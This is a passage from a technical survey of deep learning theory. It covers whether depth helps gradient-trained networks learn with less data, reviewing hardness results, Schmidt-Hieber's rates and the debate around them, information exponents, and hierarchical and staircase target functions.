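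Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, found a similar pattern with fractals. One example is the Cantor set, made by removing the middle of an interval, then repeatedly removing the middle of each remaining part. The learner has to distinguish points in the set from points in the gaps. After q steps, there are 2^q separate parts, and a network with about 2q layers of fixed width can classify the points exactly by folding the parts on top of each other. A shallow network needs a number of units that grows exponentially with q.

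Whether gradient descent finds the deep solution depends on where the points in the gaps lie. If most of them are in the large gaps from the early steps, a shallow network classifies most points correctly, and training a deep network can succeed. If most are in the tiny gaps from the last steps, shallow networks do little better than guessing, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that gradient-based training is likely to fail. They conjecture that gradient-based training of a deep network fails on any distribution that a shallow network cannot approximate.

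*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) proved part of the conjecture. If even very wide networks with two hidden layers cannot approximate a function noticeably better than predicting zero, then gradient descent on a network of any depth barely reduces the error, provided that the network starts from standard random weights and its size and the number of steps are polynomial. The paper gives Telgarsky's sawtooth as an example.

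The reason is that the gradient contains almost no information about the target. The target affects the gradient only through its average product with the network's derivatives. These derivatives vary slowly with the input at the start of training, so their product with a fast oscillation averages out to nearly zero. For a single ReLU unit of slope 1 and the sawtooth minus its mean, the average product is at most 0.02 with one composition. Each further composition divides this bound by four, so with ten compositions it is 0.00000008. Estimating the same average from a million examples gives a random error of about 0.0002, more than 2,000 times as large.

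The problem extends beyond sawtooths of one variable. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) shows that when the target is a periodic function of a weighted sum of the inputs, the gradient is almost the same whichever such function it is, and a deeper or wider network does not help. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) finds the same difficulty for a broad range of smooth input distributions. *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021) extends the difficulty from gradient methods to all polynomial-time algorithms when the outputs are noisy, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

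These results leave the lower bounds for shallow networks and kernels intact, but they make the upper bounds for deep networks much less relevant in practice, because those bounds assume an exact minimiser. For the sawtooth of one variable, the difficulty is with gradient descent, not computation in general. A program that tries each frequency in turn would quickly find the right one, though it would not need a deep network either.

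It is less clear whether training can learn the target that Parkinson and colleagues use. The target oscillates quickly, but the theorem of Malach and colleagues does not rule out learning it, because a network with two hidden layers approximates it well. Malach and colleagues do give another target that separates one hidden layer from two and that no efficient statistical-query algorithm (one that uses only approximate averages over the data) can learn. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how training affects their separation.

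The theorem's condition is also weak, since the simpler network only has to do slightly better than predicting zero. Some functions meet it even though no small shallow network can approximate them accurately, such as the fractals with most points in large gaps. Depth could therefore still reduce the number of examples gradient descent needs to learn functions that simpler networks approximate crudely and deeper ones approximate well.

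## Whether the theory describes networks that people train

The upper bounds for composite functions apply to an estimator that has the smallest sample error, or nearly the smallest, among networks with few non-zero weights. Practitioners instead run gradient descent on dense networks. When the *Annals of Statistics* published Schmidt-Hieber's paper in 2020, it also published four discussions, by Ghorbani and colleagues, Kohler and Langer, Gitta Kutyniok, and Ohad Shamir. Schmidt-Hieber answered them in a rejoinder. Much of the exchange concerned how his estimator differs from the networks used in practice.

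### Sparse weights

For a tree of 2-smooth functions of two variables, Schmidt-Hieber's theorem allows about n^(1/3) log n non-zero weights, or about 1,500 for 1.2 million examples, ignoring constants. VGG-19, an image recognition network, has about 143 million parameters and was trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that the weights in the first fully connected layer of a trained VGG-19 network followed a bell curve with slightly heavy tails, whereas in a sparse layer most weights would be zero and a few would be far from it. Of the weights in the trained layer, 98% lay between −0.0052 and 0.0057, compared with −0.0055 and 0.0052 for a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The second fully connected layer looked similar.

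Schmidt-Hieber replied that engineers can often remove about 90% of the weights in fully connected layers after training without losing performance. But the fully connected layers of VGG-19 hold 123 million parameters, so removing 90% of them would leave about 32 million in the whole network. That is 27 per image, and about 20,000 times as many as the tree example allows. Pruning starts from a trained dense network, whereas the theorem's estimator searches among sparse networks directly. Schmidt-Hieber noted that one could instead fix the sparse pattern of connections from his proof and train only those weights, though such a network might adapt less well to the data.

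VGG-19 is an imperfect test of the theorem, because most of its layers are convolutional and its task is classification, whereas Schmidt-Hieber's model is regression with noisy outputs. In the rejoinder he points out that most image labels are correct, so a learner has little noise to average out and can converge much faster. He uses this to explain why image recognition seems to need far fewer examples than regression theory requires, a mismatch that Shamir had also raised.

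Kohler and Langer showed that the rate does not require sparsity, but the depth of their fully connected networks grows like a power of n. They also argued that ReLU has little theoretical advantage over S-shaped activation functions, because a small network of S-shaped units can imitate a ReLU unit. But their construction has large weights. To imitate ReLU to within ε for inputs between −a and a, its output weights may be of order a⁶/ε², which is 10^14 for a = 100 and ε = 0.1. Kohler and Langer knew of no result in which keeping weights small gives a better rate than letting them grow no faster than a power of n. Schmidt-Hieber answered that gradient descent keeps weights small in practice, so a realistic theory should limit them.

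### The optimisation gap

Kutyniok discussed the theorem in terms of expressivity, optimisation and generalisation, which correspond to approximation error, the gap Δₙ and estimation error. The theorem controls approximation and estimation error, but the training method's gap Δₙ appears in it as an unknown.

According to the rejoinder, Ghorbani and colleagues and Shamir questioned whether a statistical analysis can ignore the algorithm. Schmidt-Hieber replied that his theorem covers every method that returns a sparse network, and that Δₙ bounds the method's excess risk from above and below. He agreed that this moves the difficulty into estimating Δₙ. Answering Kutyniok, he added that the average in Δₙ can include the algorithm's randomness, such as its random starting weights. He also defended idealisation in general, using the example of the LASSO, a standard method for sparse linear regression.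 LASSO theory usually assumes that a formula sets the penalty, while the software sets it by cross-validation, and statisticians accept the difference.

In the original paper, Schmidt-Hieber sketches one way to bound Δₙ, using work by Choromanska and colleagues. They had compared the error surface of a network with a spin glass, a model of disordered magnets from physics. The comparison suggests that all local minima have sample errors in a band just above the global minimum. If someone proved this, the width of the band would bound Δₙ for every method that ends in a local minimum, without any analysis of the method. The argument is still a heuristic, and an experiment by Ghorbani and colleagues suggests that Δₙ can depend strongly on the regression function.

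### Two functions of one direction

Ghorbani and colleagues tried to learn two functions of a single weighted sum u = θ·x:

φ₁(u) = tanh(u)/0.628

φ₂(u) = (tanh(u) − 3.422 tanh³(u) + 2.551 tanh⁵(u))/0.1275.

The input had 500 independent coordinates, each drawn uniformly between −√3 and √3, and θ was a random unit vector. The outputs had no noise, and with this scaling, always predicting zero gives an error of about 1. The networks were fully connected ReLU networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 100 units. Each was trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 150 passes over 75,000 to 250,000 examples.

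Under Schmidt-Hieber's theory, the excess risk should fall almost as fast as 1/n for both φ₁ and φ₂, because each is an infinitely smooth function of one weighted sum. In the experiment, the networks learned φ₁ even from a small sample but had difficulty with φ₂ at every depth.

Schmidt-Hieber pointed to simulations he had published with Konstantin Eckle in 2019, in which deep networks came close to the theoretical bounds on regression problems. Training could find something like the multiplication network from his proof, but only with careful initialisation. He suggested restarting training whenever it gets stuck at a large sample error. Theory developed since then suggests that restarts would not help for φ₂.

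### The lowest degree that gradient descent can detect

That theory concerns inputs whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed. A sum of 500 small terms is close to normal, so the theory should apply approximately to this experiment. Any reasonable function of a normal variable u is a constant plus a weighted sum of the Hermite polynomials u, u² − 1, u³ − 3u and so on. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) describes the information exponent k as the lowest degree, above zero, that appears in this sum. For φ₁, k = 1. Ghorbani and colleagues chose the constants in φ₂ to remove every part up to degree four. Its degree-five part is not zero, so k = 5.

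The information exponent k measures how strongly the data pull a unit towards θ at the start of training. Let m = w·θ be the overlap between the unit's weight vector w, which has length one, and the right direction θ. For a random start, m is about 1/√d, or 0.045 with 500 inputs. The average product of the target and the unit's output is a power series in m whose first non-constant term is of order m^k, so the pull towards θ is of order m^(k−1). The pull does not depend on m for φ₁, but for φ₂ it is proportional to m⁴, which is about 1/250,000 at the start.

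A rough calculation turns this into a number of examples. Suppose that SGD uses a new example at every step, and write η for the step size. A step increases m by about ηm^(k−1). The noise in the gradient of a single example has length about √d and points almost entirely in irrelevant directions, so rescaling w to length one reduces m by about η²dm. For k of at least 3, the pull wins only if η is below about m^(k−2)/d, which is d^(−k/2) at the start. At that step size, m takes about

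m/(ηm^(k−1)) = d^(k−1)

steps to double, and each step consumes one example. The pull grows with m, so later doublings take fewer steps. With 500 inputs and k = 5, the total is about 62.5 billion examples, 250,000 times as many as the largest sample in the experiment.

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (*Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, 2023) credit Ben Arous and colleagues with proving that d^(k−1) examples are enough and that SGD needs that many if it uses each example only once. They show that running the same algorithm on a smoothed version of the loss reduces the number to d^(k/2), or 5.6 million here. This matches a known lower bound for methods that learn only from averages of the output multiplied by a function of the input.

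Restarting does not help because almost every random start is equally bad. With 500 inputs, the probability that a random direction overlaps θ by more than 0.5 is below 10^(−30).

The result of Ben Arous and colleagues assumes that SGD takes very small steps and rescales w after each one. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the lower bound to ordinary SGD, which needs roughly d^(k−1) steps when k is at least 2. It also considers more general predictors, including deep networks. This fits the finding that additional layers did not help with φ₂.

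### Using each example more than once

The networks in the experiment were trained on every example 150 times, and reusing examples can greatly change how many are needed. The first gradient step on an example (x, Y) moves the unit's weights in the direction of x by an amount proportional to ηY. When the same example is used again, the unit's weighted sum has shifted by about ηY‖x‖², or about ηYd. The second gradient therefore contains a nonlinear function of Y, as if the outputs had been transformed before training, and a transformed output can have a lower information exponent than the original.

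The generative exponent, k*, is the lowest exponent that any transformation can produce. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) reports that SGD needs about d^(k*−1) examples, and at least about d, when it uses each example twice. For polynomial targets, reusing examples with the right settings reduces this to about d, up to logarithmic factors.

The function φ₂ is not a polynomial, but a direct calculation shows that its generative exponent is 1. As u increases from 0, φ₂ rises to 1.70 at u = 0.35, falls to −0.96 at u = 1.19, and then climbs towards 1.01 without exceeding 1.02. Because φ₂ is odd, it never exceeds 0.96 for negative u. Its output is therefore above 1.02 only when u lies between 0.14 and 0.59, so replacing each output by 1 when it is above 1.02 and by 0 otherwise gives a variable that is correlated with u.

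This also gives a simple way to find θ, which is to average the inputs whose output is above 1.02. About one example in six qualifies, or about 12,500 in a sample of 75,000. Their average has a component of 0.36 along θ and a random error of length about 0.2 in the other 499 directions. After rescaling to length one, its overlap with θ is about 0.87. With 250,000 examples, the overlap is 0.96. The experiment therefore had more than enough data to find the direction, and the networks failed because of how they were trained.

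The table compares the three training methods for 500 inputs, without constants and logarithms.

| Training method | Examples needed | φ₁ (k = 1, k* = 1) | φ₂ (k = 5, k* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, each example used once | d^(k−1), at least d | 500 | 62.5 billion |
| SGD on a smoothed loss, each example used once | d^(k/2), at least d | 500 | 5.6 million |
| SGD, each example used twice, suitable step size | d^(k*−1), at least d | 500 | 500 |

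The step size may explain why 150 passes did not help. *From Information to Generative Exponent* finds that the step size η determines which exponent applies. When η is much smaller than 1/d, the shift ηYd is negligible and the information exponent governs training even if the data repeat. This explanation is a guess, because Ghorbani and colleagues do not give their step size and their networks had many units learning at once.

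Reusing examples does not remove every obstacle. If the target is even, meaning that u and −u give the same output, no transformation of the outputs can reveal the sign of u, and k* is at least 2. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies the quadratic case, where SGD needs about d log d examples if it uses each only once. Full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole sample at every step, needs fewer. The saving cannot be much more than a factor of log d, about 6 for 500 inputs, because a learner needs roughly d examples to determine d unknown weights. Earlier analyses of full-batch training often gave worse bounds than for SGD because they required the gradient on the sample to be close to its average for all weights at once. The paper cites concurrent work by Montanari and Wang, who derive sharp thresholds at which full-batch gradient descent finds the first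 relevant directions of a multi-index model.

### Fitting noisy data exactly

Many trained networks have almost no error on their training sample and still predict new cases well. Ghorbani and colleagues cite a popular explanation, implicit regularisation, in which the dynamics of SGD control the network's complexity without an explicit penalty. On this view, the theorem's limit on non-zero weights may be unnecessary. Schmidt-Hieber conjectured that implicit regularisation is not enough when the outputs are noisy. He expects a network trained until it fits every output exactly to be inconsistent, meaning that its excess risk does not go to zero as n grows.

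His argument uses a simplified shallow network with one input. The inner weights all equal 1, the ReLU units are slightly smoothed, and the breakpoints are fixed, with at least one between each pair of neighbouring training inputs. SGD started from zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared outer weights, which in this network equals the integral of the squared second derivative of the network's function. The natural cubic spline has the smallest such integral among all curves through the data points, so the trained network ends up close to it.

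The spline fits the noise. If the noise is symmetric, four neighbouring outputs all lie on the same side of f with probability 1/8, whatever the sample size. On the stretches between such points, the spline typically differs from f by an amount comparable to the noise. More data make these stretches shorter but do not reduce the share of the input range that they cover, so the excess risk cannot vanish.

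This covers only one input and fixed inner weights. Schmidt-Hieber believes that deep networks behave similarly but offers no proof. He acknowledges that fitting noisy data exactly is not always harmful, because Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov found estimators that do so and still converge fast.

Michael Kohler and Adam Krzyżak proved a weaker statement in 2021. According to *Analysis of the expected L2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023), they showed that deep networks with more weights than examples can minimise the sample error and still miss the minimax rate. This does not show that such networks fail to converge, so the full conjecture remains open. Because of this result, Kohler, Krzyżak and their co-authors prevent exact fitting in their own theorems about gradient descent.

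### Rates for deep networks trained by gradient descent

*Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2022) studies a network made of a huge number of small deep networks side by side, whose outputs are combined in a weighted sum. The activation function is the S-shaped logistic function. The output weights start at zero. The inner weights start at random values within a constant times log² n of zero, and the weights on the inputs start in a range n^(1/(1+d)) times as wide. Gradient descent then minimises the sample error plus a penalty on the squared output weights. The steps are tiny, and training stops when their sizes add up to about log n.

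The number of small networks is n^(6d+r+2), where n is the number of examples, d is the number of inputs, and r, the width of each network, is at least 2d. That is 10^20 networks with one input, r = 2 and 100 examples, and at least n^82 with ten inputs. With so many random networks, some are likely to be close to what the regression function requires. Training increases the output weights of these networks and hardly changes the inner weights. For β between ½ and 1, the excess risk falls at a rate arbitrarily close to n^(−1/(1+d)). This is the minimax rate for β = ½ but is too slow for larger β, and Kohler and Krzyżak attribute the slower rate to their proof.

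The paper also covers sums of functions that each depend on only d* of the inputs, for which the rate is close to n^(−1/(1+d*)). With ten inputs and functions of two variables, this is n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/11). But the network has a separate part for each of the 45 pairs of inputs, so the designer supplies the structure and training does not have to find it. A kernel method could do the same by summing one kernel per pair.

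Later papers removed the restrictions. *Analysis of the expected L2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* drops the penalty. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network*, reaches the rate n^(−2β/(2β+d)+ε) for every β ≥ ½ and any ε > 0. He attributes the lack of overfitting to the weights remaining bounded during training, which keeps the network in a class with a moderate covering number even though it has far more weights than examples.

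Kohler also notes that the same rate holds if gradient descent changes only the output weights. If the inner weights and the number of steps are fixed and the output weights start at zero, the prediction is a weighted sum of the observed outputs, apart from a cut-off on extreme values. The network is then essentially a linear estimator. This does not worsen the rate for functions that are merely smooth, because linear estimators already reach the minimax rate for them.

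The August 2026 theorem of Kohler and colleagues replaces the loss of ε with a power of log n and uses a more familiar network. The network is initially fully connected, with logistic units, but connections are randomly removed before training so that each unit after the first hidden layer keeps only r inputs from the layer below. Output weights start at zero, inner weights within a fixed range, and input weights within a range of order n^(1/(2β+d)) log n. Each gradient step starts with a size of 1/n, which is halved until the sample error falls by enough or the size reaches a set minimum. Training stops once the step sizes add up to 1, which takes at least n steps.

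The excess risk is then at most of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)) (log n)^(4dL+3), where L is the number of hidden layers. If the inputs lie close enough to a d*-dimensional surface, d* replaces d in the exponent of n, provided that the user sets the range of the input weights to match. The number of units per layer and the number of steps are polynomial in n, but the polynomials are enormous. The theorem requires r to be at least 4(β + d)², L at least log₂(β + d), and the width to grow faster than

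n^(8L·r^(L−1)·(d+1)+10).

With one input and β = 1, this is n^26. With ten inputs and β = 2, the exponent is about 67 billion, and the power of log n in the bound is 163.

In simulations with one input, Kohler and colleagues used a much smaller network, with four hidden layers of 2,000 units and r = 8. They chose the stopping point and the range of the input weights on held-out data. With 100 examples and the higher of two noise levels, the median error over 50 samples was 0.0086, compared with 0.0136 for an ordinary network with three hidden layers and 0.0076 for a smoothing spline. The spline had the lowest median error in five of the six settings, and the ordinary network with five hidden layers had the lowest in the sixth. The theorem does not cover the test function, which has a jump, and simulations with one input cannot show whether the method works in high dimension.

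None of these theorems gives the fast rate for composite functions. Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, write that nobody knows whether gradient descent achieves this rate without a network or number of steps that grows exponentially with n. They also call learning the inner weights "not important", which is true for the smooth functions they study.

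A proof that works equally well with fixed inner weights cannot succeed for composite functions. Single ReLU units with unknown directions are simple examples of such functions. With ten inputs, Schmidt-Hieber's estimator learns them at the rate n^(−2/3) up to logarithms, while linear estimators can do no better than n^(−0.23). According to Schmidt-Hieber's rejoinder, Shamir had already cited a related theorem in the 2020 exchange, under which approximating a single neuron with a basis expansion requires either huge coefficients or a number of basis functions that grows exponentially with d.

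## Whether gradient descent can turn depth into a saving of data

When the target function is only assumed to be smooth, gradient descent can train deep networks to the minimax rate, but depth cannot improve that rate. Showing that depth lets trained networks learn from less data requires a class of target functions, a proof that a specified training procedure fits a deep network to them from few examples, and a proof that shallower learners need more examples or fail. The last proof is easiest for kernel methods, harder for shallow networks that learn their features, and harder still for networks with any fixed number of layers.

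Malach and colleagues showed that gradient descent fails, at every depth, to learn functions that simpler networks cannot approximate even weakly. For gradient descent to learn a target with a deeper network but not with a shallower one, the target must therefore have an easy part that simple networks can learn and a hard part that they cannot, and learning the easy part must help with the hard part.

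The results also count examples differently from the minimax theory, which fixes d. Here d grows, and the question is what power of d gives enough examples for a small error. Most of the theorems assume noiseless outputs.

### Beating kernels, then one hidden layer

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, studied targets of the form

F(x) + αG(F(x)),

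where F and G are functions that smooth shallow networks can compute and α is a small number. The learner is a residual network with two hidden layers, in which the output of the first hidden layer goes both to the second and directly to the final sum. Stochastic gradient descent trains both hidden layers together. The first learns F, and the second uses F to learn G(F(x)). For any distribution of inputs, the squared error falls to about α⁴, while a learner that finds only F is left with about α².

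In the main example, F consists of weighted sums of the inputs and G is a polynomial of degree k. For certain simple input distributions, no kernel method gets its error below α² on 99% of these targets, even with the network's number of examples raised to the power k/2. The guarantee for the network requires about d/α⁸ examples, which is 10 billion for d = 100 and α = 0.1, ignoring constants.

This separates networks from kernels but does not show that the second hidden layer is necessary. The targets in the example are multi-index models, which shallow networks can also learn much faster than kernels. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) proves a separation from fixed features for a network with one hidden layer, when that layer is trained with a single gradient step.

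Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, proved that shallow networks fail on a target that a slightly deeper network learns. The target equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. The deeper network has one hidden layer of S-shaped units with fixed random weights and a clipped ReLU at the output. Gradient descent trains only the output unit, and the number of examples, units and steps is polynomial in the input dimension d.

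For one sequence of input distributions with heavy tails, no algorithm can return a shallow network with squared error below a constant times 1/d⁴ in less than exponential time. For another sequence, with bounded inputs, gradient descent on a shallow network needs exponentially many steps to get the error below even a constant. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) gives the polynomial for the stronger network as about d³⁶ examples, or 10³⁶ for ten inputs.

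Nichani and colleagues reduced the required sample size to d² or d⁴ for a richer class of targets, g(xᵀAx), where xᵀAx is a weighted sum of products of two input coordinates and g is an unknown function of one variable. The inputs are uniform on a sphere. The network has two hidden layers, and the first keeps its random starting weights. Training takes one gradient step on the second hidden layer, redraws that layer's biases at random, and then fits the output weights to a fresh sample with a penalty on their squares.

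After the gradient step, every unit in the second hidden layer receives the same function of x, up to scale and sign:

φ(x) = the average of Yᵢ k(x, Xᵢ) over the sample,

where k is the kernel of the random first layer. This averaging multiplies the part of the target of degree j by about d^(−j). The target averages zero and is even (x and −x give the same output), so its lowest part is quadratic, and the higher parts shrink by at least another factor of d². For large d, xᵀAx is nearly normally distributed, which makes the quadratic part of g(xᵀAx) nearly proportional to xᵀAx itself. One step thus finds the right feature, and the output layer only has to fit a function of one variable.

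The quadratic feature has about d²/2 unknown coefficients, so d² examples is a natural requirement. The theorem guarantees learning from about d² examples, up to logarithmic factors, if the first layer's activation has no constant or linear part, and from about d⁴ otherwise. With d = 100, these are about 10,000 and 100 million examples. If g is a polynomial of degree 3, a kernel method needs about d⁶ examples, or 10^12.

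For the lower bound, Nichani and colleagues choose g to be a ReLU and A to have eigenvalues of equal size, half positive and half negative. For a shallow network to match the accuracy of the deeper one, its width or its largest weight must then grow faster than any power of d. If its width is polynomial in d, gradient descent with a stable step size would therefore take more than polynomially many steps to reach the weights it needs.

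The deeper network's accuracy guarantee is modest, because its error bound levels off at about d^(−1/6) as n grows instead of going to zero. With d = 1,000 and a constant of 1, the bound is 0.32, compared with an error of about 0.68 from always predicting the average. When g is a polynomial of degree p, Nichani and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that shallow networks need a number of samples that is a power of d, with an exponent that grows with p.

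### Lowering the dimension layer by layer

The first hidden layer learns nothing in either of these separations from shallow networks. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, train all the layers. Their inputs are d independent normal variables, and their basic target is

f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = [P(u₁·x) + … + P(u_r·x)]/√r.

P is a polynomial of degree k. The directions u₁, …, u_r are unknown and orthogonal, and their number r grows like d^ε for some ε between 0 and 1, so f is not a multi-index model with a fixed number of directions.

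The running example has r = √d, g = tanh and a cubic P. With d = 10,000, there are 100 directions, and a learner has to find 100 × 10,000 = 1 million numbers to know them. Once it has them, the effective dimension falls from 10,000 to 100, because h is a cubic polynomial in 100 variables. Once it has h, the effective dimension falls to 1, because only a function of one variable remains to be learned.

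A shallow network can make the first reduction but not the second. After learning the directions, it fits f with a polynomial in the 100 new variables, and each additional degree requires 100 times as much data. A network with two hidden layers can represent h in its second layer and then fit g all at once.

| Learner | Part of the target | Examples | For d = 10,000 | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
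| Kernel method | quadratic part | d² | 10⁸ | proved |
| Kernel method | cubic part | d³ | 10^12 | proved |
| One hidden layer | all parts up to degree 3 | d^1.5 | 10⁶ | heuristic and simulation |
| One hidden layer | next part, of degree 6 | d³ | 10^12 | heuristic |
| Two hidden layers | the whole function | d^1.5 | 10⁶ | proved for similar targets |

In the theorem for two hidden layers, gradient descent first updates only the first layer, for a number of steps that grows like a power of log d. Each step uses about d^(1+ε) new examples, and the algorithm rescales every unit's weights to length one. The first layer's units end up as random combinations of the relevant directions. The algorithm then resets the second layer and takes one large gradient step on about d^(kε) new examples, after correcting for correlations between those units. Without this correction, the step would need d^(2kε)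 examples. Finally, ridge regression fits the output weights on a small extra sample. All the sample sizes include an extra factor of d^δ, where δ can be as small as desired.

The theorem also requires both hidden layers to have somewhat more than d^(kε) units. In the example, this is over a million units per layer and a trillion weights between them. The activation has to be analytic, which excludes ReLU. The Hermite expansion of g must have a linear part but no parts of degree 2 to k, which excludes the running example because tanh has a part of degree 3. Dandi and colleagues regard the exclusion of degrees 2 to k as a technical restriction that more gradient steps could remove.

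They do not prove that shallow networks need more data, but their simulations support the heuristic argument. On a target like the running example, a shallow network and a network with two hidden layers both began to learn at about d^1.5 examples, but the deeper one reached a lower error than the shallow one can reach according to the heuristic. The deeper networks did so with ordinary minibatch training, whether the layers learned one after another or together.

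For more than two hidden layers, Dandi and colleagues define trees of such functions, with fewer features at each level. Their theorem for these trees assumes that the earlier layers have recovered their features perfectly, and shows only that one gradient step then finds the next feature.

### Random hierarchy models

For a different family of targets, there is a theorem that covers the whole chain of layers. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced random hierarchy models, which imitate how sentences and pictures consist of parts within parts. Suppose there are 10 classes. The model replaces the class with a pair of high-level symbols, chosen at random from m = 10 equivalent pairs, called synonyms. It then replaces each symbol with one of that symbol's own 10 synonymous pairs of lower-level symbols, and repeats this once more,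 so that after L = 3 levels the input is a string of 8 symbols. The learner sees only the strings and their classes, and has to predict the class of new strings.

If each level has an alphabet of 10 symbols, all 10⁸ strings of length 8 are possible. Changing one symbol can change the class, and the class depends on all eight, so neither smoothness nor a small number of relevant directions helps. In experiments, deep networks nevertheless learned such tasks from about

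(number of classes) × m^L

examples, which is 10,000 here. Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers did this, and so did fully connected networks of more than L layers.

Networks with one hidden layer learned the task only after training on a fixed share of all possible strings, a number that grows exponentially with string length. Cagnetta and colleagues tested these networks only on strings of four symbols. Deep networks also needed exponentially many examples when their weights barely moved, as in the neural tangent kernel regime, and they therefore learned almost no features. This held even when their architecture matched the hierarchy.

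The number m^L comes from the amount of data needed to tell which pairs are synonyms. Two synonymous pairs always give the same class probabilities, because the class affects them only through the symbol they stand for. Two pairs that are not synonyms give slightly different probabilities. The difference shrinks by a factor of about √m at every level between the pair and the class, so at the bottom it is about m^(−L/2), or 0.03 in the example. An average over N cases has an error of about 1/√N, so detecting this difference takes about m^L = 1,000 occurrences of each pair. A learner that groups the synonyms can then replace each pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the string, and repeat the process.

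Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that a trained network can do this. Their convolutional network has one layer for each level. Each layer passes each pair through fixed random sine and cosine features and multiplies the result by a trainable matrix. Training starts with the layer next to the input, where gradient descent fits the matrix to predict the class from the first pair in the string alone, using a fresh sample and a penalty on the squared weights. The matrix then turns any pair into an estimate of its class probabilities, so synonyms get almost the same output. The next layer takes these outputs as its symbols.

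The number of examples is m^L times a polynomial in the other parameters, such as the alphabet size and L. In the regime the paper studies, where m, the alphabet size and the number of symbols per group are all of order log d, this polynomial grows more slowly than any power of d. The numbers of units and gradient steps are also polynomial. The theorem assumes that non-synonymous groups differ enough in their class probabilities. Ren, Dandi and colleagues prove that randomly drawn rules satisfy this with high probability, provided the first symbol of each group is evenly distributed.

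Each layer is a linear estimator on its own, since it solves a ridge regression on fixed features, but the network as a whole is not linear because the inputs to every later layer depend on the classes in earlier samples. The theorem therefore shows how a stack of ridge regressions can learn features. But the designer has to know how many symbols form a group, and only the result for the deep network is proved. Experiments and a heuristic argument support the conjecture that a shallow network needs about m^d examples for strings of length d (10⁸ in the example).

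### Staircases

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, gave a very simple example of an easy part that leads to a hard one. The inputs are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target is

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_k.

With 30 inputs and k = 10, a residual network with five layers of 40 ReLU units learned this staircase almost perfectly. The same network, trained only on the staircase's last term, a product of ten inputs, never did better than chance.

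The lone product is one of 30,045,015 products of ten of the 30 inputs, and a learner learns nothing about which one it is until it tries it. In the staircase, the learner can detect x₁ immediately, and each later term adds one input to the previous term, so the second term has only 29 candidates. Finding all ten terms takes at most 30 + 29 + … + 21 = 255 trials.

Abbe and colleagues prove that a deep network with quadratic activations learns every function of this kind if the non-zero coefficients are neither very small nor very large. The numbers of examples and training steps are polynomial in d and the number of terms. Training goes layer by layer and unit by unit. The theorem gives no lower bound for shallow networks, and later work showed that networks with one hidden layer learn related functions when only a fixed number of inputs matter.

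### Constant against logarithmic depth

A staircase grows by one input per step, so reaching a product of 64 inputs takes 64 steps. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, allow each step to multiply several products that the network has already learned. Products can then double in length with each layer, so a product of 64 inputs takes six steps.

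Their main example is a family that they call deep quadratic functions. For d = 8, one member is

f(x) = (1/√3) [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂⋯x₈ ].

The inputs are again 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of the three groups of terms accounts for a third of the variance. The other functions in the family pair the inputs and products differently. Eight inputs can be paired in 105 ways and the four resulting products in 3 ways, so the family has 105 × 3 = 315 functions. The learner does not know the pairing.

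Each layer of the network takes the original inputs and the outputs of the previous layer and forms all products of at most two of them. Only the weights on these products are trainable. The candidate products in the table include the constant and the single factors.

| Layer | Available factors | Candidates | New products found | Coefficient in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 inputs | 37 | x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆, x₇x₈ | 0.29 |
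| 2 | 8 inputs, 4 pairs | 79 | x₁x₂x₃x₄, x₅x₆x₇x₈ | 0.41 |
| 3 | 8 inputs, 4 pairs, 2 products of four | 106 | x₁x₂⋯x₈ | 0.58 |

x₁x₂ can be identified in the first layer because different products of ±1 inputs are uncorrelated. The average of Y·x₁x₂ is therefore close to 0.29, while the average of Y·x₁x₃ is close to 0. With 1,000 examples, each average is uncertain by about 0.03. The first layer cannot form x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the second can, by multiplying x₁x₂ by x₃x₄. The third can then multiply the two products of four. The theorem adds one more layer, here the fourth, to fit the coefficients to the final accuracy.

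The algorithm trains the network one layer at a time by coordinate descent. Each layer gets a fresh sample and starts with all its weights at zero. Gradient descent adjusts one weight at a time, and the algorithm sets the weight back to zero if it ends up small. Training the weights in sequence also removes duplicates. In the third layer, for example, x₃x₄ is available both directly and as the product of x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃x₄, since x₁² = x₂² = 1. The weight on whichever version is trained first fits the whole coefficient, leaving nothing for the other to fit.

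With 64 inputs, no layer has more than 8,129 candidates, compared with 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) products in total. This mainly saves computation. By a rough estimate that treats the averages as normally distributed, testing 8,129 candidates takes about 15,000 examples per layer, while testing all 2⁶⁴ products at once would take about 69,000. An exhaustive search would need no more data than the deep network, but it would take too much computation to run.

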